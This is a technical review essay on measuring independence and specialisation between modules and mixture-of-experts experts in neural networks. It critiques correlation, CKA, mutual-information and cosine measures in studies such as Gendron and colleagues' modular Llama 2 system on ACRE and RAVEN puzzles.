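A single counterexample from a pair of 25-neuron modules is enough to prove that sparse wiring does not guarantee specialisation, but it cannot show how often sparsely wired modules fail to specialise in large models. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that their task may be too simple for specialisation to emerge, and other researchers have found that training on many tasks encourages it.

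Mittal and colleagues' modular networks also differ from large mixture-of-experts models in ways that affect collapse. They ran every module on every input and had exactly as many modules as rules, whereas a large model's router selects only a few of many experts for each token. Developers of large models may also penalise uneven use of the experts during training. Mittal and colleagues mention such a penalty as a possible remedy but did not include one. As the example with equal weights showed, this penalty can prevent collapse without producing specialisation.

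A bigger obstacle is that the correct division of labour in real data is unknown. The experts of a multilingual model might specialise by language, by language family or by something nobody has thought of, and a low score for one of these divisions does not show whether the experts follow another. Researchers could impose a division, for example by sending each language to its own expert, and see whether the model improves. That would show whether the division is useful, but not whether an ordinary model has learned it.

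None of these four groups measured how the correlation between two frozen modules changes from training data to new data. Mittal and colleagues tested accuracy under a shift, and the others mostly varied the training data. How reliably a rise in Pearson correlation or CKA detects a loss of independence is therefore still unknown, even in networks where the correct division of labour is known. Béna and Goodman's design would suit such a test. A researcher could use unrelated digits to train pairs of modules with different numbers of cross-connections, measure the leakage in each pair, and then compare the modules' activations on unrelated and matching digits.

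## A language model built from separate modules, measured in training and at test time

Gendron and colleagues built a language model from modules that they hoped would act as independent causal mechanisms. They measured the correlation between the modules during fine-tuning and again at test time. This came close to comparing the activations of the same modules on training data and on new data, which none of the synthetic experiments did. The correlation fell during fine-tuning but was higher at test time. They concluded that all the modules still relied on a mechanism inherited from the pretrained model.

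The study appeared in 2024 and used the smallest version (7 billion parameters) of Llama 2, a language model from 2023. Its results apply to models of that generation.

### Four copies of one pretrained model

The system has a router, a domain-invariant module and two domain-specific modules. Each is a copy of Llama 2 with its own low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small trainable correction to weights that otherwise stay frozen. Where the original model uses a weight matrix W, the adapted copy uses

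W + BA,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16.8 million entries, while a B with eight columns and an A with eight rows have only 65,536 between them. Training usually starts with B at zero, so the copies are identical at first and diverge only as their adapters learn.

Unlike the experts in a mixture of experts, each module here is a whole language model, and the router assigns whole inputs instead of single tokens. It turns every token into a vector, called an embedding, and adds up the distances from these embeddings to each of two centroids, which mark the centres of two clusters of inputs. The input goes to the domain-specific module whose centroid has the smaller total. The router learns from its own loss,

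L_route = MSE(sg(c), h) + 0.25 · MSE(c, sg(h)),

where h is a token's embedding, c is the chosen centroid, MSE is the mean squared difference, and sg marks a value that training treats as fixed. Minimising this loss draws the embeddings towards the centroid and, with a quarter of the weight, the centroid towards the embeddings.

All the modules process every input, but the system gives a weight of zero to the output of the domain-specific module that the router did not choose. The domain-invariant module always contributes. The system takes the last hidden state (the final-layer representation) of each active module and rescales the two to have the same mean and variance across the batch. It then joins the two vectors end to end, and a single output layer converts the result into probabilities for the next word.

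### The penalty on mutual information

Fine-tuning minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

L = L_out + 0.1 L_inv + 0.1 L_dom + 0.1 L_route + 0.01 L_MI.

L_out is the prediction error of the whole system. L_inv and L_dom are the errors of the domain-invariant module and the active domain-specific module when each predicts alone. L_MI is the penalty for dependence, the sum of the mutual information between the last hidden state of the domain-invariant module and that of each domain-specific module. It does not cover dependence between the two domain-specific modules.

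In the first version of the paper, from February 2024, Gendron and colleagues explain that each module needs its own prediction loss because, without it, the domain-invariant module could make all the predictions while the domain-specific modules produced the same uniform output for every input. An output that never changes has no mutual information with anything, so the penalty would also be at its minimum.

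Gendron and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that their modules are causally independent, meaning that an intervention on one module's hidden state would not change another's. They prove this for the router, which has a separate loss. For the other modules, they find a causal path through training. A domain-specific module affects the error of the whole system, and this error determines the next update to the domain-invariant module, which then affects what the other domain-specific module learns. They argue that this path disappears if the mutual information is zero.

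That step is doubtful, because mutual information measures dependence between the modules' hidden states over a set of inputs, whereas the path comes from the shared output layer that combines the modules. Replacing one module's output with noise would raise the system's error and change the other module's update, even if the two hidden states had been statistically independent until then.

The path disappears after training because the weights are frozen. The modules run side by side, and editing one adapter cannot change another module's hidden state. The modules are therefore functionally independent at test time up to the output layer, even if their activations are strongly correlated.

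### Two puzzles in two formats

Gendron and colleagues used text versions of two sets of visual puzzles. In one set, ACRE, each puzzle gives a model six examples of objects beside a light that is on or off, and the model has to work out which objects turn it on. In one puzzle, a red metal sphere and a yellow rubber cube appear together and the light is on. If the model is then asked whether the sphere alone would turn on the light, the correct answer is "undetermined", because the cube might have been responsible. Each puzzle comes either in ordinary sentences or in a symbolic format that replaces objects and answers with numbers.

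RAVEN is a text version of a well-known kind of intelligence test. A model receives eight patterns and picks the ninth from eight candidates. One sequence has lime squares in three sizes, yellow circles in the same three sizes, and white hexagons in two of those sizes, so the answer is the white hexagon in the third size.

Each dataset has two shifted test sets. One ACRE set contains combinations of shape and colour that never occur in training, and the other has more examples in which the light is on. The RAVEN training puzzles have one figure per pattern, while the shifted sets have either four figures or one figure inside another.

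The router learned to separate the two formats. On all three ACRE test sets, it sent every puzzle written in sentences to one domain-specific module and every symbolic puzzle to the other. The "domains" are therefore two ways of writing the same problem. Both modules have to work out which objects turn on the light, so we should expect some similarity between them even if each works perfectly.

### Accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning

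The main comparison is with a single copy of Llama 2 fine-tuned on both formats. The tables also include a pair of models, each fine-tuned on one format, with every puzzle sent to the model for its format. All figures are percentages of correct answers, with the sentence format before the slash and the symbol format after it.

| ACRE | Familiar | New combinations | More lights on |
|---|---|---|---|
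| Llama 2, no fine-tuning | 1.4 / 0.3 | 24.4 / 0.1 | 28.8 / 0.1 |
| Single fine-tuned model | 83.2 / 89.1 | 83.2 / 88.1 | 91.1 / 89.1 |
| Separate pair, perfect routing | 99.7 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99.4 / 99.9 |
| Full modular system | 65.3 / 95.0 | 66.3 / 93.1 | 63.4 / 90.1 |
| System trained without domain-invariant module | 87.1 / 92.1 | 84.2 / 94.1 | 82.2 / 89.1 |
| Domain-invariant module alone | 89.1 / 92.1 | 85.1 / 94.1 | 92.1 / 89.1 |
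| Matching domain-specific module alone | 87.1 / 91.1 | 82.2 / 90.1 | 82.2 / 89.1 |

| RAVEN | Familiar | Four figures | One inside another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no fine-tuning | 2.6 / 14.9 | 7.3 / 12.1 | 0.0 / 0.1 |
| Single fine-tuned model | 99.0 / 100 | 67.3 / 74.3 | 67.3 / 19.8 |
| Separate pair, perfect routing | 97.7 / 96.5 | 55.7 / 44.2 | 53.6 / 6.4 |
| Full modular system | 100 / 98.0 | 70.3 / 70.3 | 51.5 / 22.8 |
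| System trained without domain-invariant module | 100 / 73.2 | 52.5 / 51.5 | 45.5 / 16.8 |
| Domain-invariant module alone | 100 / 99.0 | 63.4 / 69.3 | 55.4 / 23.8 |
| Matching domain-specific module alone | 98.0 / 98.0 | 60.4 / 63.4 | 38.6 / 22.8 |

The full modular system beat the single fine-tuned model in six of twelve comparisons and lost in the other six. Gendron and colleagues don't state how many puzzles each test set contains, but nearly all the accuracies they measured themselves are multiples of 1/101, which suggests about 101. If so, the modular system's largest win was by six puzzles, while four of its losses were by 16 to 28. On the hardest test, the symbolic puzzles with one figure inside another, it won by three puzzles.

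The results for the domain-invariant module alone better support the abstract's claim that causal constraints "can improve out-of-distribution performance". This module did at least as well as the single model in all six ACRE comparisons, but did worse in four of the six on RAVEN.

On ACRE puzzles written as sentences, the domain-invariant module alone got 89.1 per cent right and the domain-specific module alone got 87.1, but the full system got only 65.3. The output layer may be the cause, since Gendron and colleagues warn that it can favour one module at the other's expense. When they gave each module its own output layer and combined the probabilities, accuracy rose to 92.1 per cent. But it also rose to 90.1 per cent when they changed only the clustering method, although they saw no clear difference in how the inputs were routed. They fine-tuned each version once, so some of these differences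 may be due to chance.

It is also unclear whether separating the formats helps. The pair of separate models was almost perfect on ACRE, but on RAVEN the single model trained on both formats beat it in all six comparisons. The pair's results come from an earlier paper, so differences in training may have contributed to the gap.

### The correlations in training and at test time

During fine-tuning, Gendron and colleagues tracked the Pearson correlation and the mutual information between the modules' last hidden states. Both measures fell considerably on the two datasets, though the modules stayed correlated. Each row below lists the test-time correlations for the three pairs of modules, in the same order.

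| Test data | Correlations between modules |
|---|---|
| ACRE, familiar | 0.70, 0.70, 0.63 |
| ACRE, shifted | 0.70, 0.69, 0.64 |
| RAVEN, familiar | 0.77, 0.79, 0.78 |
| RAVEN, shifted | 0.77, 0.79, 0.78 |

Gendron and colleagues describe these correlations as higher than those during training, and they attribute the fall during fine-tuning to the penalty. But if the copies started out identical, their correlation was initially 1, and training them on different inputs would lower it even without a penalty. Gendron and colleagues report no run with all the modules but no penalty. On RAVEN, the three test correlations are within 0.02 of one another even though the penalty applies to only two of the pairs, which is some evidence that the penalty had little lasting effect.

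The table also shows that distribution shift did not cause the higher correlation at test time. The correlation was already high on familiar puzzles, and no pair's correlation changed by more than 0.01 on shifted ones. ACRE might be a weak test because Llama 2's embeddings of its familiar and shifted puzzles overlap, but RAVEN's familiar and shifted puzzles form separate clusters. On RAVEN's harder shifted set, the full system's accuracy on symbols fell from 98.0 per cent to 22.8 per cent, yet the correlations stayed the same to two decimal places.

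The gap between training and testing must have another cause. The penalty may have reduced dependence only on the fine-tuning puzzles, each of which the modules processed three times. That would explain why unseen puzzles from the same source gave a higher correlation. A small test set is a less likely cause, because chance pushes CKA upwards but only makes a signed Pearson correlation vary around zero.

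Differences in measurement could also explain the gap between the training and test correlations. The training curves come from a network whose weights were still changing, while the test values come from the finished network. The two measurements may also have used different batches or mixtures of formats. Gendron and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations by running the finished network on its training puzzles with the code they used for the test. A correlation of about 0.7 would mean that the gap came from measurement, and a much lower one would mean that the penalty had fitted the training examples.

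### What the Pearson coefficient compares

The paper does not specify which numbers went into each Pearson coefficient, so it is unclear what a value of 0.7 means. The coefficient could be an average over pairs of matching neurons, with each pair correlated across many inputs, or it could be the correlation between two modules' hidden states for a single input, taken across all 4,096 neurons.

The two methods can give very different results. A fixed pattern that all the hidden states share inflates the correlation across neurons, just as a shared mean inflates an uncentred cosine. If the pattern accounts for 70 per cent of the variance across neurons and the rest is unrelated between modules, the correlation across neurons is 0.70 for any dataset, while the correlation across inputs is zero. A fixed pattern inherited from Llama 2 would explain why the correlations barely changed on shifted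 data, but it would not mean that the modules respond to puzzles in the same way.

Even a correlation across inputs depends on how the researcher groups them. If the calculation pools sentences and symbols, any neuron that distinguishes the two formats in Llama 2 will tend to do so in every copy, which raises the correlation. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) shows this effect in language models' answers rather than their activations. The researchers gave eight classifiers 20 prompts, 100 times each. The correlations between the classifiers' answers ranged from −0.10 to 0.15 when the researchers calculated them separately for each prompt and averaged the results, but reached 0.69 when they pooled all the prompts.

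Repeating one prompt would be useless with Gendron and colleagues' modules, because a frozen module gives the same hidden state each time. The nearest equivalent would be to compute the correlation separately within each group of puzzles that have the same format and correct answer.

### A mutual information estimate that is too low

The reported mutual information is hard to reconcile with these correlations. Gendron and colleagues state that it was close to zero after about 50 training steps and that the loss quickly fell below 0.0001. For two Gaussian variables, a mutual information of 0.0001 nats (units based on natural logarithms) corresponds to a correlation of about 0.014, and a correlation of 0.70 corresponds to 0.34 nats. If the plotted loss includes its weight of 0.01, the mutual information could be as high as 0.01 nats, but the correlation would still be only 0.14.

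Hidden states need not be Gaussian, but the modules' accuracy leads to the same conclusion. On familiar ACRE puzzles in sentences, the domain-invariant module was right 89.1 per cent of the time and the domain-specific module 87.1. Both must therefore have been right, and so have agreed, on at least 76.2 per cent of the puzzles. If each gives the three possible answers equally often, independent modules would agree on only a third. The mutual information must then be at least

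0.762 ln(0.762 / 0.333) + 0.238 ln(0.238 / 0.667) ≈ 0.38 nats.

Two modules that both solve the puzzles can't be statistically independent, because each module's hidden state reveals the answer. Reducing the prediction losses therefore conflicts with reducing the penalty, and the accuracies show that the modules did not become independent.

The estimator offers a likely explanation for the low figure. Gendron and colleagues treat each hidden state as a list of logits, scores that a softmax converts into probabilities. For an input c, this gives every neuron i in one module a probability p(i | c) and every neuron j in the other a probability q(j | c). They then average over the inputs in a batch. They don't spell out the joint probability for a single input, but since the modules run separately, the natural choice is the product. With a batch of 16, this gives

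P(i, j) = (1/16) Σ p(i | c) q(j | c).

In effect, the estimator draws one neuron at random from each module, favouring those with high activations, and measures how much one neuron's identity reveals about the other's. This differs from measuring how much one complete hidden state reveals about another.

An example with two inputs and two neurons per module shows how far the estimate can fall below the true mutual information. Both modules have activations of 0.1 and −0.1 for one input, and −0.1 and 0.1 for the other. Because the modules are identical, each neuron's correlation across inputs is 1. The true mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because either module's hidden state identifies the input. But the softmax turns the activations into probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. The four joint probabilities are then 0.2525 or 0.2475, close to the 0.25 expected from independent modules,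 so the estimate is only 0.00005 nats. Multiplying every activation by ten raises the estimate to 0.18 nats, although the correlation is still 1.

Fine-tuning could therefore have lowered the penalty by shrinking the differences between inputs, without making the modules more independent. If the penalty applies before the shared rescaling step, that step would undo much of the shrinkage before the output layer, so predictions would not necessarily get worse. Whether this happened depends on the size of the activations, which the paper does not report.

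Under this reading, the estimate cannot exceed the true mutual information for the inputs in the batch, because drawing a single neuron from a hidden state can only lose information. With 16 inputs, it also cannot exceed ln 16, or 2.77 nats. Since the estimate is a lower bound, a value close to zero does not establish independence.

An upper bound would be more informative for this purpose, since the true value could not exceed it. *The Scaling Law for LoRA Base on Mutual Information Upper Bound* (2025) proposes such a bound on the mutual information between a large model's hidden states and those of its adapter. The paper does not compare several adapted modules with one another.

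### The case for a shared pretrained mechanism

Gendron and colleagues base their conclusion partly on the layers before the last one. They measured the correlation between every pair of layers, both within each module and across modules. Within a module, neighbouring layers formed blocks, with high correlation inside each block and low correlation outside it. They count five clear blocks on ACRE and similar but less distinct ones on RAVEN. The blocks reappear when they compare different modules, which they take as a sign that the modules have similar mechanisms.

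They infer that fine-tuning adds specialised knowledge to this common basis but that the basis remains the main mechanism, especially at test time. The published conclusion is more cautious than the one in the first version of the paper, whose main text relied on mutual information and had no section on correlation. On the project's web page, *Independent Causal Language Models*, Gendron, Nguyen and colleagues also describe the modules as only partly approximating independent mechanisms.

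The inference is plausible, since every module contains the same frozen weights and a small adapter is unlikely to remove all trace of them from 32 layers. But the correlations don't show how much of the similarity comes from those weights. If each hidden state is the sum of a common part and an unrelated part with the same variance in both modules, a correlation of 0.70 means the common part accounts for 70 per cent of the variance. The common part could include inherited computations, anything both modules learned from the same puzzles, or their shared knowledge of the correct answer.

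Adapters can become alike through training. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) reports this for CLIK, a system that generates a different LoRA adapter for each context. The researchers used cosine similarity to compare the weight changes BA between contexts, early and late in training. In the matrices that bring information into a layer's feed-forward block, the weight changes were very similar across contexts and became slightly more so. In the matrices that carry information out of the block, they varied more with the context. The researchers compared weights, not activations, and CLIK generates all its adapters with one network, whereas Gendron and colleagues gave each module its own adapter and trained the adapters together on one combined loss. Even so, the result suggests that a common part need not come from pretraining alone.

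Because the inherited weights are frozen, the neurons in each adapted module still correspond to those in the original Llama 2. A researcher could therefore run the original model on the same puzzles and subtract its hidden states from those of each module. If the differences were uncorrelated across inputs, the modules' similarity would come mostly from what they had inherited, whereas a strong correlation would mean that the adapters had learned similar changes. To identify which computations the modules rely on, the researcher would also have to alter the inherited weights in one module and measure which abilities suffer.

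### A module that collapsed

In another experiment, Gendron and colleagues trained the system on ACRE and then on RAVEN. Neural networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one, and separate modules might prevent this. The system had four domain-specific modules this time, so that RAVEN could have two of its own.

After training on ACRE and then RAVEN, the modular system kept most of its accuracy on ACRE puzzles written in symbols, but not on those written in sentences. It solved 90.1 per cent of familiar ACRE puzzles in symbols, compared with 95.0 per cent for the system trained on ACRE alone and 37.6 per cent for a single model fine-tuned on the two datasets in turn. On ACRE puzzles in sentences, the modular system scored 8.9 per cent and the single model 7.9 per cent. The modular system trained on both datasets did better on shifted RAVEN puzzles than the one trained on RAVEN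 alone. For example, on puzzles in sentences with one figure inside another, its accuracy was 83.3 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent.

One of the four modules had a very low correlation with the others, so by correlation alone it would count as the most independent. The correlation between its own layers was also very low. Gendron and colleagues conclude that the module had collapsed, so that its output no longer depended on its input, and they blame this for the poor performance.

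The paper describes module 2 inconsistently, both as well matched to RAVEN puzzles written in sentences and as the module that collapsed. The system scored 100 per cent on familiar RAVEN puzzles written in sentences and failed on ACRE puzzles written in sentences, so the label is probably wrong in one of the two places.

Gendron and colleagues also state that training on RAVEN left the ACRE modules unchanged, because the router did not activate them. If so, none of them could have collapsed during that training. One possible explanation is that the penalty, as written, applies to every domain-specific module, while the prediction loss that helps prevent collapse applies only to the active one. The penalty might then have kept changing an idle module, with no prediction loss to keep it useful. They did not test this.

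### Later evidence

There seems to be no published replication of these measurements, on Llama 2 or on a newer model. Recent work on similar questions has measured behaviour instead. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (ICLR 2026) trained language models on observations from artificial causal systems with known rules. The models learned individual mechanisms, and coped with shifted data if training had included some examples of the shift. They struggled to combine mechanisms into new chains and to handle new causal structures. This agrees with the poor results on RAVEN's unfamiliar layouts, but doesn't show whether correlated modules contributed to those results.

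## Observations of experts in mixture-of-experts networks

Gendron and colleagues could compare their modules directly because every module processed every puzzle. The experts in most large language models rarely process the same token. Calculating a correlation requires an activation from both experts for each input, so researchers must first choose which tokens to use, and that choice can determine the result.

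### Which tokens to compare

The simplest method is to bypass the router and run one fixed set of tokens through every expert. This gives as much data as the researcher wants, but much of it comes from tokens that the router would never send to one of the two experts being compared. Training has done little to shape that expert's output on such tokens, and the model never computes it in normal use.

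The alternative is to keep only the tokens that the router sends to both experts. The model really uses these outputs, but there are few of them. If the router picks k of n experts for each token, an average pair of experts shares a fraction

k(k − 1) / n(n − 1)

of the tokens. With 128 experts and eight per token, this is 0.34 per cent, so a text of 100,000 tokens gives each pair about 345 shared tokens. For two unrelated experts with 768 neurons each and Gaussian activations, ordinary CKA would average about 0.69 on the shared tokens and 0.008 on the whole text. If the router picks only one expert per token, no pair shares any.

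The two methods can disagree even with unlimited data. Suppose each token has a property x, with values symmetric around zero. Expert A outputs x and receives every token. Expert B outputs |x|, the absolute value of x, but the router sends it only tokens with a positive x. The two outputs are identical on the shared tokens, so their correlation there is 1, but their correlation on all tokens is 0. Both values are correct. The first shows that B duplicates A's output wherever the model uses B, and the second shows that the two experts compute different functions.

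The router's selection of tokens can also create a correlation between experts' outputs. Suppose A outputs u and B outputs v, two unrelated Gaussian properties with mean 0 and variance 1, and the router sends a token to both experts only if u + v is positive. A shared token with a low u must have a high v, so the correlation is −0.47 on shared tokens, although it is 0 across all tokens. If both properties have a mean of 3 in new data, nearly every token goes to both experts and the correlation on shared tokens rises to about 0. A researcher who used only shared tokens would see a large change after the shift, although neither expert's function had changed and the two properties were still unrelated.

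The 2026 studies described here all compare experts on the same inputs, regardless of which experts the router would have chosen. Their results are therefore more direct evidence of what the experts can compute than of what they contribute to the model.

### Vision experts on two sets of photographs

In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) built image networks in which three shared blocks of layers come before the router. The router picks two experts from a set of 4, 8 or 16. Each expert has two further blocks and its own readout, the layers that produce its final vector for the image. The networks learned by matching altered copies of the same photograph, using 100,000 unlabelled photographs from the STL10 dataset.

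The researchers tested the experts on 8,000 other STL10 photographs in ten classes and on THINGS, a dataset of 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. They treated THINGS as out-of-distribution.

The router sent most experts mainly animals or mainly inanimate objects, which suggested that the experts specialised by category. Tangtartharakul and Storrs then passed every image through every expert and looked for the images that produced the longest readout vectors. On STL10, one expert seemed to prefer deer. On THINGS, the same expert responded most to grainy images with fine detail, whatever they showed. The familiar data had made a preference for a texture look like a preference for an object, just as a redness detector would look like a square detector if all the squares were red.

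Tangtartharakul and Storrs also described each of the 1,854 kinds of object by 66 properties based on human judgements, such as "animal-related" or "metallic". In a network with four experts, these properties accounted for 42 to 54 per cent of the variation in the router's scores, but only 13 to 20 per cent of the variation in how strongly the experts responded. For one expert, the best predictor of the router's score was whether the object was related to animals, but the best predictor of the expert's own response was a fine-grained pattern, so routing statistics alone would have been misleading about this expert.

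To compare what the experts represent, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each expert's readout to distinguish every pair of categories. The patterns of accuracy were much the same for all four experts on both STL10 and THINGS. Every expert separated animate from inanimate categories well, but was worse at separating categories within either group. Tangtartharakul and Storrs call the experts' representational geometries "strikingly similar", even though the experts preferred different images.

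By this measure, the shift to THINGS did not change how the experts relate to one another, but the measure is indirect. Two experts can both distinguish dogs from lorries, one by outline and the other by surface texture, so equal accuracies do not establish that their activations are correlated. The accuracies may also be similar because the output of the three shared blocks already separates the categories. Béna and Goodman found that even untrained modules can pass a test of this kind. Running the same classifiers on the output of the shared blocks would show how much the experts add.

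Tangtartharakul and Storrs did find differences between experts in a finer comparison. They trained ten networks of each size, compared the experts' readouts for 1,854 THINGS images by representational similarity analysis, and grouped the experts that scored as similar. One group responded most to animals and irregular textures, and the other to artificial objects with regular shapes. The experts can therefore separate similar broad categories, but they arrange individual images differently. This analysis used only THINGS, so it doesn't show whether the two groups are equally distinct on STL10.

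### Cosine similarity on unseen styles of picture

In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) measured experts on new data with a more direct score. They used OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, repeating this with each style as the unseen one.

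Their own system, MESSI, has six experts. Its training encourages each expert to represent a class of object the same way across the styles it handles, and penalises correlation between the outputs of different experts. The researchers compared MESSI with GMoE, an earlier mixture of experts for unfamiliar styles, and OMoE, which makes its experts' outputs closer to perpendicular. All three use the same size of pretrained image encoder.

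| | GMoE | OMoE | MESSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine similarity between experts | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on unseen art | 71.5% | 71.1% | 76.1% |
| Accuracy on unseen clip art | 58.0% | 57.8% | 61.2% |
| Accuracy on unseen product pictures | 81.2% | 80.9% | 82.2% |
| Accuracy on unseen real-world photographs | 83.2% | 83.0% | 84.9% |
| Average accuracy | 73.5% | 73.2% | 76.1% |

MESSI has the least similar experts and the highest accuracy on every style. But OMoE is slightly less accurate than GMoE even though its experts are far less similar, so reducing similarity is not enough to improve accuracy.

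Results from training variants of MESSI on PACS, another collection with four styles, support the same conclusion. Without the penalty on similar experts, the mean cosine rose from about 0 to 0.36 and accuracy fell from 90.9 to 88.8 per cent. When the researchers kept the penalty but removed the term that aligns styles, the cosine stayed at about 0 but accuracy fell more, to 86.9 per cent.

The difference between 0.92 and 0.01 is also partly due to how Nguyen and colleagues measured the outputs. They took GMoE's outputs from its last mixture-of-experts layer, but MESSI's from a separate set of experts attached after the encoder. They also did not centre the outputs, so a shared mean may have inflated GMoE's score.

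Conversely, a cosine near zero does not show that two experts are independent. MESSI adds up the weighted outputs of its experts and passes the sum to one classifier. Expert A could respond to a chair by activating neuron 1, and expert B by activating neuron 2, with both neurons raising the classifier's score for "chair". The cosine between their output vectors would then be 0, even though each expert's output could be predicted perfectly from the other's.

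Many of the outputs in the comparison also have little effect on the models' predictions. On the unseen OfficeHome styles, an average of 54 per cent of GMoE's experts and 38 per cent of MESSI's were "dead", meaning the router gave them almost no weight. If three of six experts are dead, 12 of the 15 pairs include at least one of them. GMoE's 0.92 may therefore be a poor measure of the similarity between the experts that the router uses.

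MESSI's router gives some weight to every expert, but on PACS it gave about 99.9 per cent of the weight for a typical image to one expert. This estimate comes from the average entropy of the weights, 0.007 nats, and assumes that the entropy is similar for all images. For most pairs of experts and most images, the cosine therefore compares two outputs that have almost no effect on the model's answer. Weighting each pair by how much the router uses both experts would make the measurement reflect the model's behaviour more closely.

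### Language-model experts under four routing methods

The way developers train a router affects how similar its experts become. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Function Over Form*, trained language models with 4.8 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 0.5 billion. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 128 experts, and the router picks eight per token. The researchers compared several ways of preventing collapse or redundancy, and measured the experts' similarity under four of them:

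- Auxfree adjusts a bias on each expert's score until all the experts receive similar numbers of tokens.
- Global-LBL adds a penalty for uneven use of the experts, calculated over the whole training batch.
- Orth-loss penalises similarity between the vectors that the router uses to score different experts.
- Global-DO-loss, their own method, penalises experts for receiving the same tokens.

The last method gives each expert a string with a one for each token it received and a zero for each token it did not. The distance between two experts is the number of positions at which their strings differ. With m tokens, k experts per token and n experts in total, the distances over all ordered pairs add up to 2mk(n − k), so no router can increase every distance at once. The loss instead makes the distances more equal, which separates experts with a large overlap and brings idle experts back into use.

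After training, He and colleagues bypassed the router and ran a fixed set of tokens through every expert. They computed linear CKA from the 768 activations inside each expert, before its final output. They report the square root of the usual score, which makes small differences easier to see. In this table, the usual score is the average of the squares of their reported values, calculated from the mean and standard deviation they give.

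| Routing method | Layer 4, as reported | Layer 4, usual CKA | Layer 8, as reported | Layer 8, usual CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxfree | 0.263 | 0.070 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Global-LBL | 0.089 | 0.008 | 0.077 | 0.006 |
| Orth-loss | 0.084 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.007 |
| Global-DO-loss | 0.086 | 0.007 | 0.071 | 0.005 |

He and colleagues treat a reported score above 0.1, which is only 0.01 on the usual CKA scale, as excessive similarity. By that standard, Auxfree's experts are redundant in both layers. This fits the explanation He and colleagues propose, that forcing all experts to take equal numbers of tokens gives each a less distinctive set of tokens. However, a usual CKA of 0.070 is still low in absolute terms.

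The differences between the other three methods are too small to interpret. He and colleagues used ordinary CKA, not the debiased version, and did not report the number of tokens. With 10,000 tokens and an effective dimension of 70, two unrelated experts would score 0.007 by chance, and this chance level may differ between the methods.

He and colleagues also state that a score of 1 means two representations are identical up to an invertible linear transformation. This is wrong for CKA, which is invariant only to rotation (including reflection) and uniform scaling. Suppose one expert has two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and another has the same two neurons but with one neuron's activations multiplied by ten. An invertible linear map converts either representation into the other, but the usual CKA is 0.71 and its square root is 0.85.

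Two experts that encode the same information can score below 1, so the mistake exaggerates how strongly low scores indicate that experts encode different information.

Low similarity also did not guarantee a better model. Orth-loss had the lowest CKA in layer 4, but its router made little use of many experts, and the model scored 34.4 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. He and colleagues attribute the low score to this collapse. Their comparison of experts could not have detected it, because they bypassed the router, which gave idle experts as many tokens as busy ones. Auxfree, which had the most similar experts, scored 36.9 per cent, and Global-DO-loss scored 37.2 per cent.

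### Subtracting the common backbone

Experts built on the same pretrained model can look alike because of what they inherit from it, and this may be true of Gendron and colleagues' modules. In *FlyPrompt*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) remove the inherited part before computing CKA. Their image system trains in a single pass over a stream of data whose classes change over time. Each expert is a prompt, a small set of trainable vectors that alters how a frozen pretrained network (the backbone) processes an image.

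The researchers run the same images through the network once with each expert's prompt and once with only the parts that all the experts share. If Z₁ is the matrix of activations with expert 1's prompt and Z₀ is the matrix without any expert's prompt, they compute

R₁ = Z₁ − Z₀,

do the same for every other expert, and calculate CKA between the remainders.

For example, suppose two experts have one neuron each, and each neuron's activation is the backbone's response, with variance 9, plus a change due to the prompt, with variance 1. If the two changes are unrelated to each other and to the backbone's response, the correlation between the experts is 0.9 and their CKA is 0.81. Subtracting the backbone's response leaves only the changes, and CKA falls to 0.

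The subtraction can also create similarity. Suppose instead that both prompts cancel the backbone's response, leaving two unrelated signals with variance 1. The experts' activations then have a CKA of 0. Subtracting the backbone's response adds the same term, with a minus sign, to both remainders, which gives them a CKA of 0.81. This value reflects the large change that both prompts made to the backbone's response, not a similarity between the experts' activations. A full comparison therefore needs CKA both before and after the subtraction.

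Yan and colleagues present the scores as heatmaps for three image datasets and conclude that the experts, both in their own system and in earlier ones, specialise in distinct sets of features. One earlier system, MVP, ended training with an accuracy of 63.2 per cent on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, compared with 86.8 per cent for FlyPrompt. They also found that earlier systems performed worse even when the researchers sent each image to a suitable expert, so experts can differ from one another and still perform poorly.

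### Penalties on similarity and the faithfulness of explanations

Observation alone can't show how similarity between experts affects a model. In *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) varied this similarity by training models with different penalties on it, then tested whether explanations of the models' predictions became more accurate.

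Their main model combines several kinds of input, such as a film's plot summary and its poster. Each kind of input has its own expert for the information unique to it. Another expert handles information that the inputs share, and one more handles information that appears only when the model combines them. Every expert processes every example, so the researchers did not have to choose which inputs to compare.

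Kim and colleagues tried three penalties. The first reduces the squared cosine similarity between two experts' vectors for the same example. The second reduces linear CKA. The third reduces the correlations between differently numbered neurons in two experts, but not between neurons with the same number. This third penalty is therefore zero for two identical experts if the neurons within each are uncorrelated, even though their CKA is 1.

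In this study, an explanation is a ranking of the input features by how much they contributed to a prediction. To test a ranking, the researchers replaced the top 5 to 25 per cent of features with average values and measured how far the model's score for its original answer fell. A large fall means the ranking identified features that the model relied on. They also kept only the top features and replaced the rest. In that test, a small fall is better.

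Kim and colleagues report that reducing the similarity between experts consistently improved both results on three datasets (app screens, hospital records and films) while maintaining task performance. They saw similar trends in a standard mixture of experts without assigned roles. They interpret this to mean that overlap between experts blurs their assigned roles, so an explanation may no longer reflect the evidence behind a prediction.

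How they chose the penalty's strength weakens this conclusion. For each penalty and dataset, they tried 18 strengths and discarded those that reduced performance by more than two percentage points. From the rest, they chose the one that gave the most faithful explanations on validation data, measured by how much more the score fell when they masked the top-ranked features than when they masked random ones. The comparison model had no penalty, so it had only one setting.

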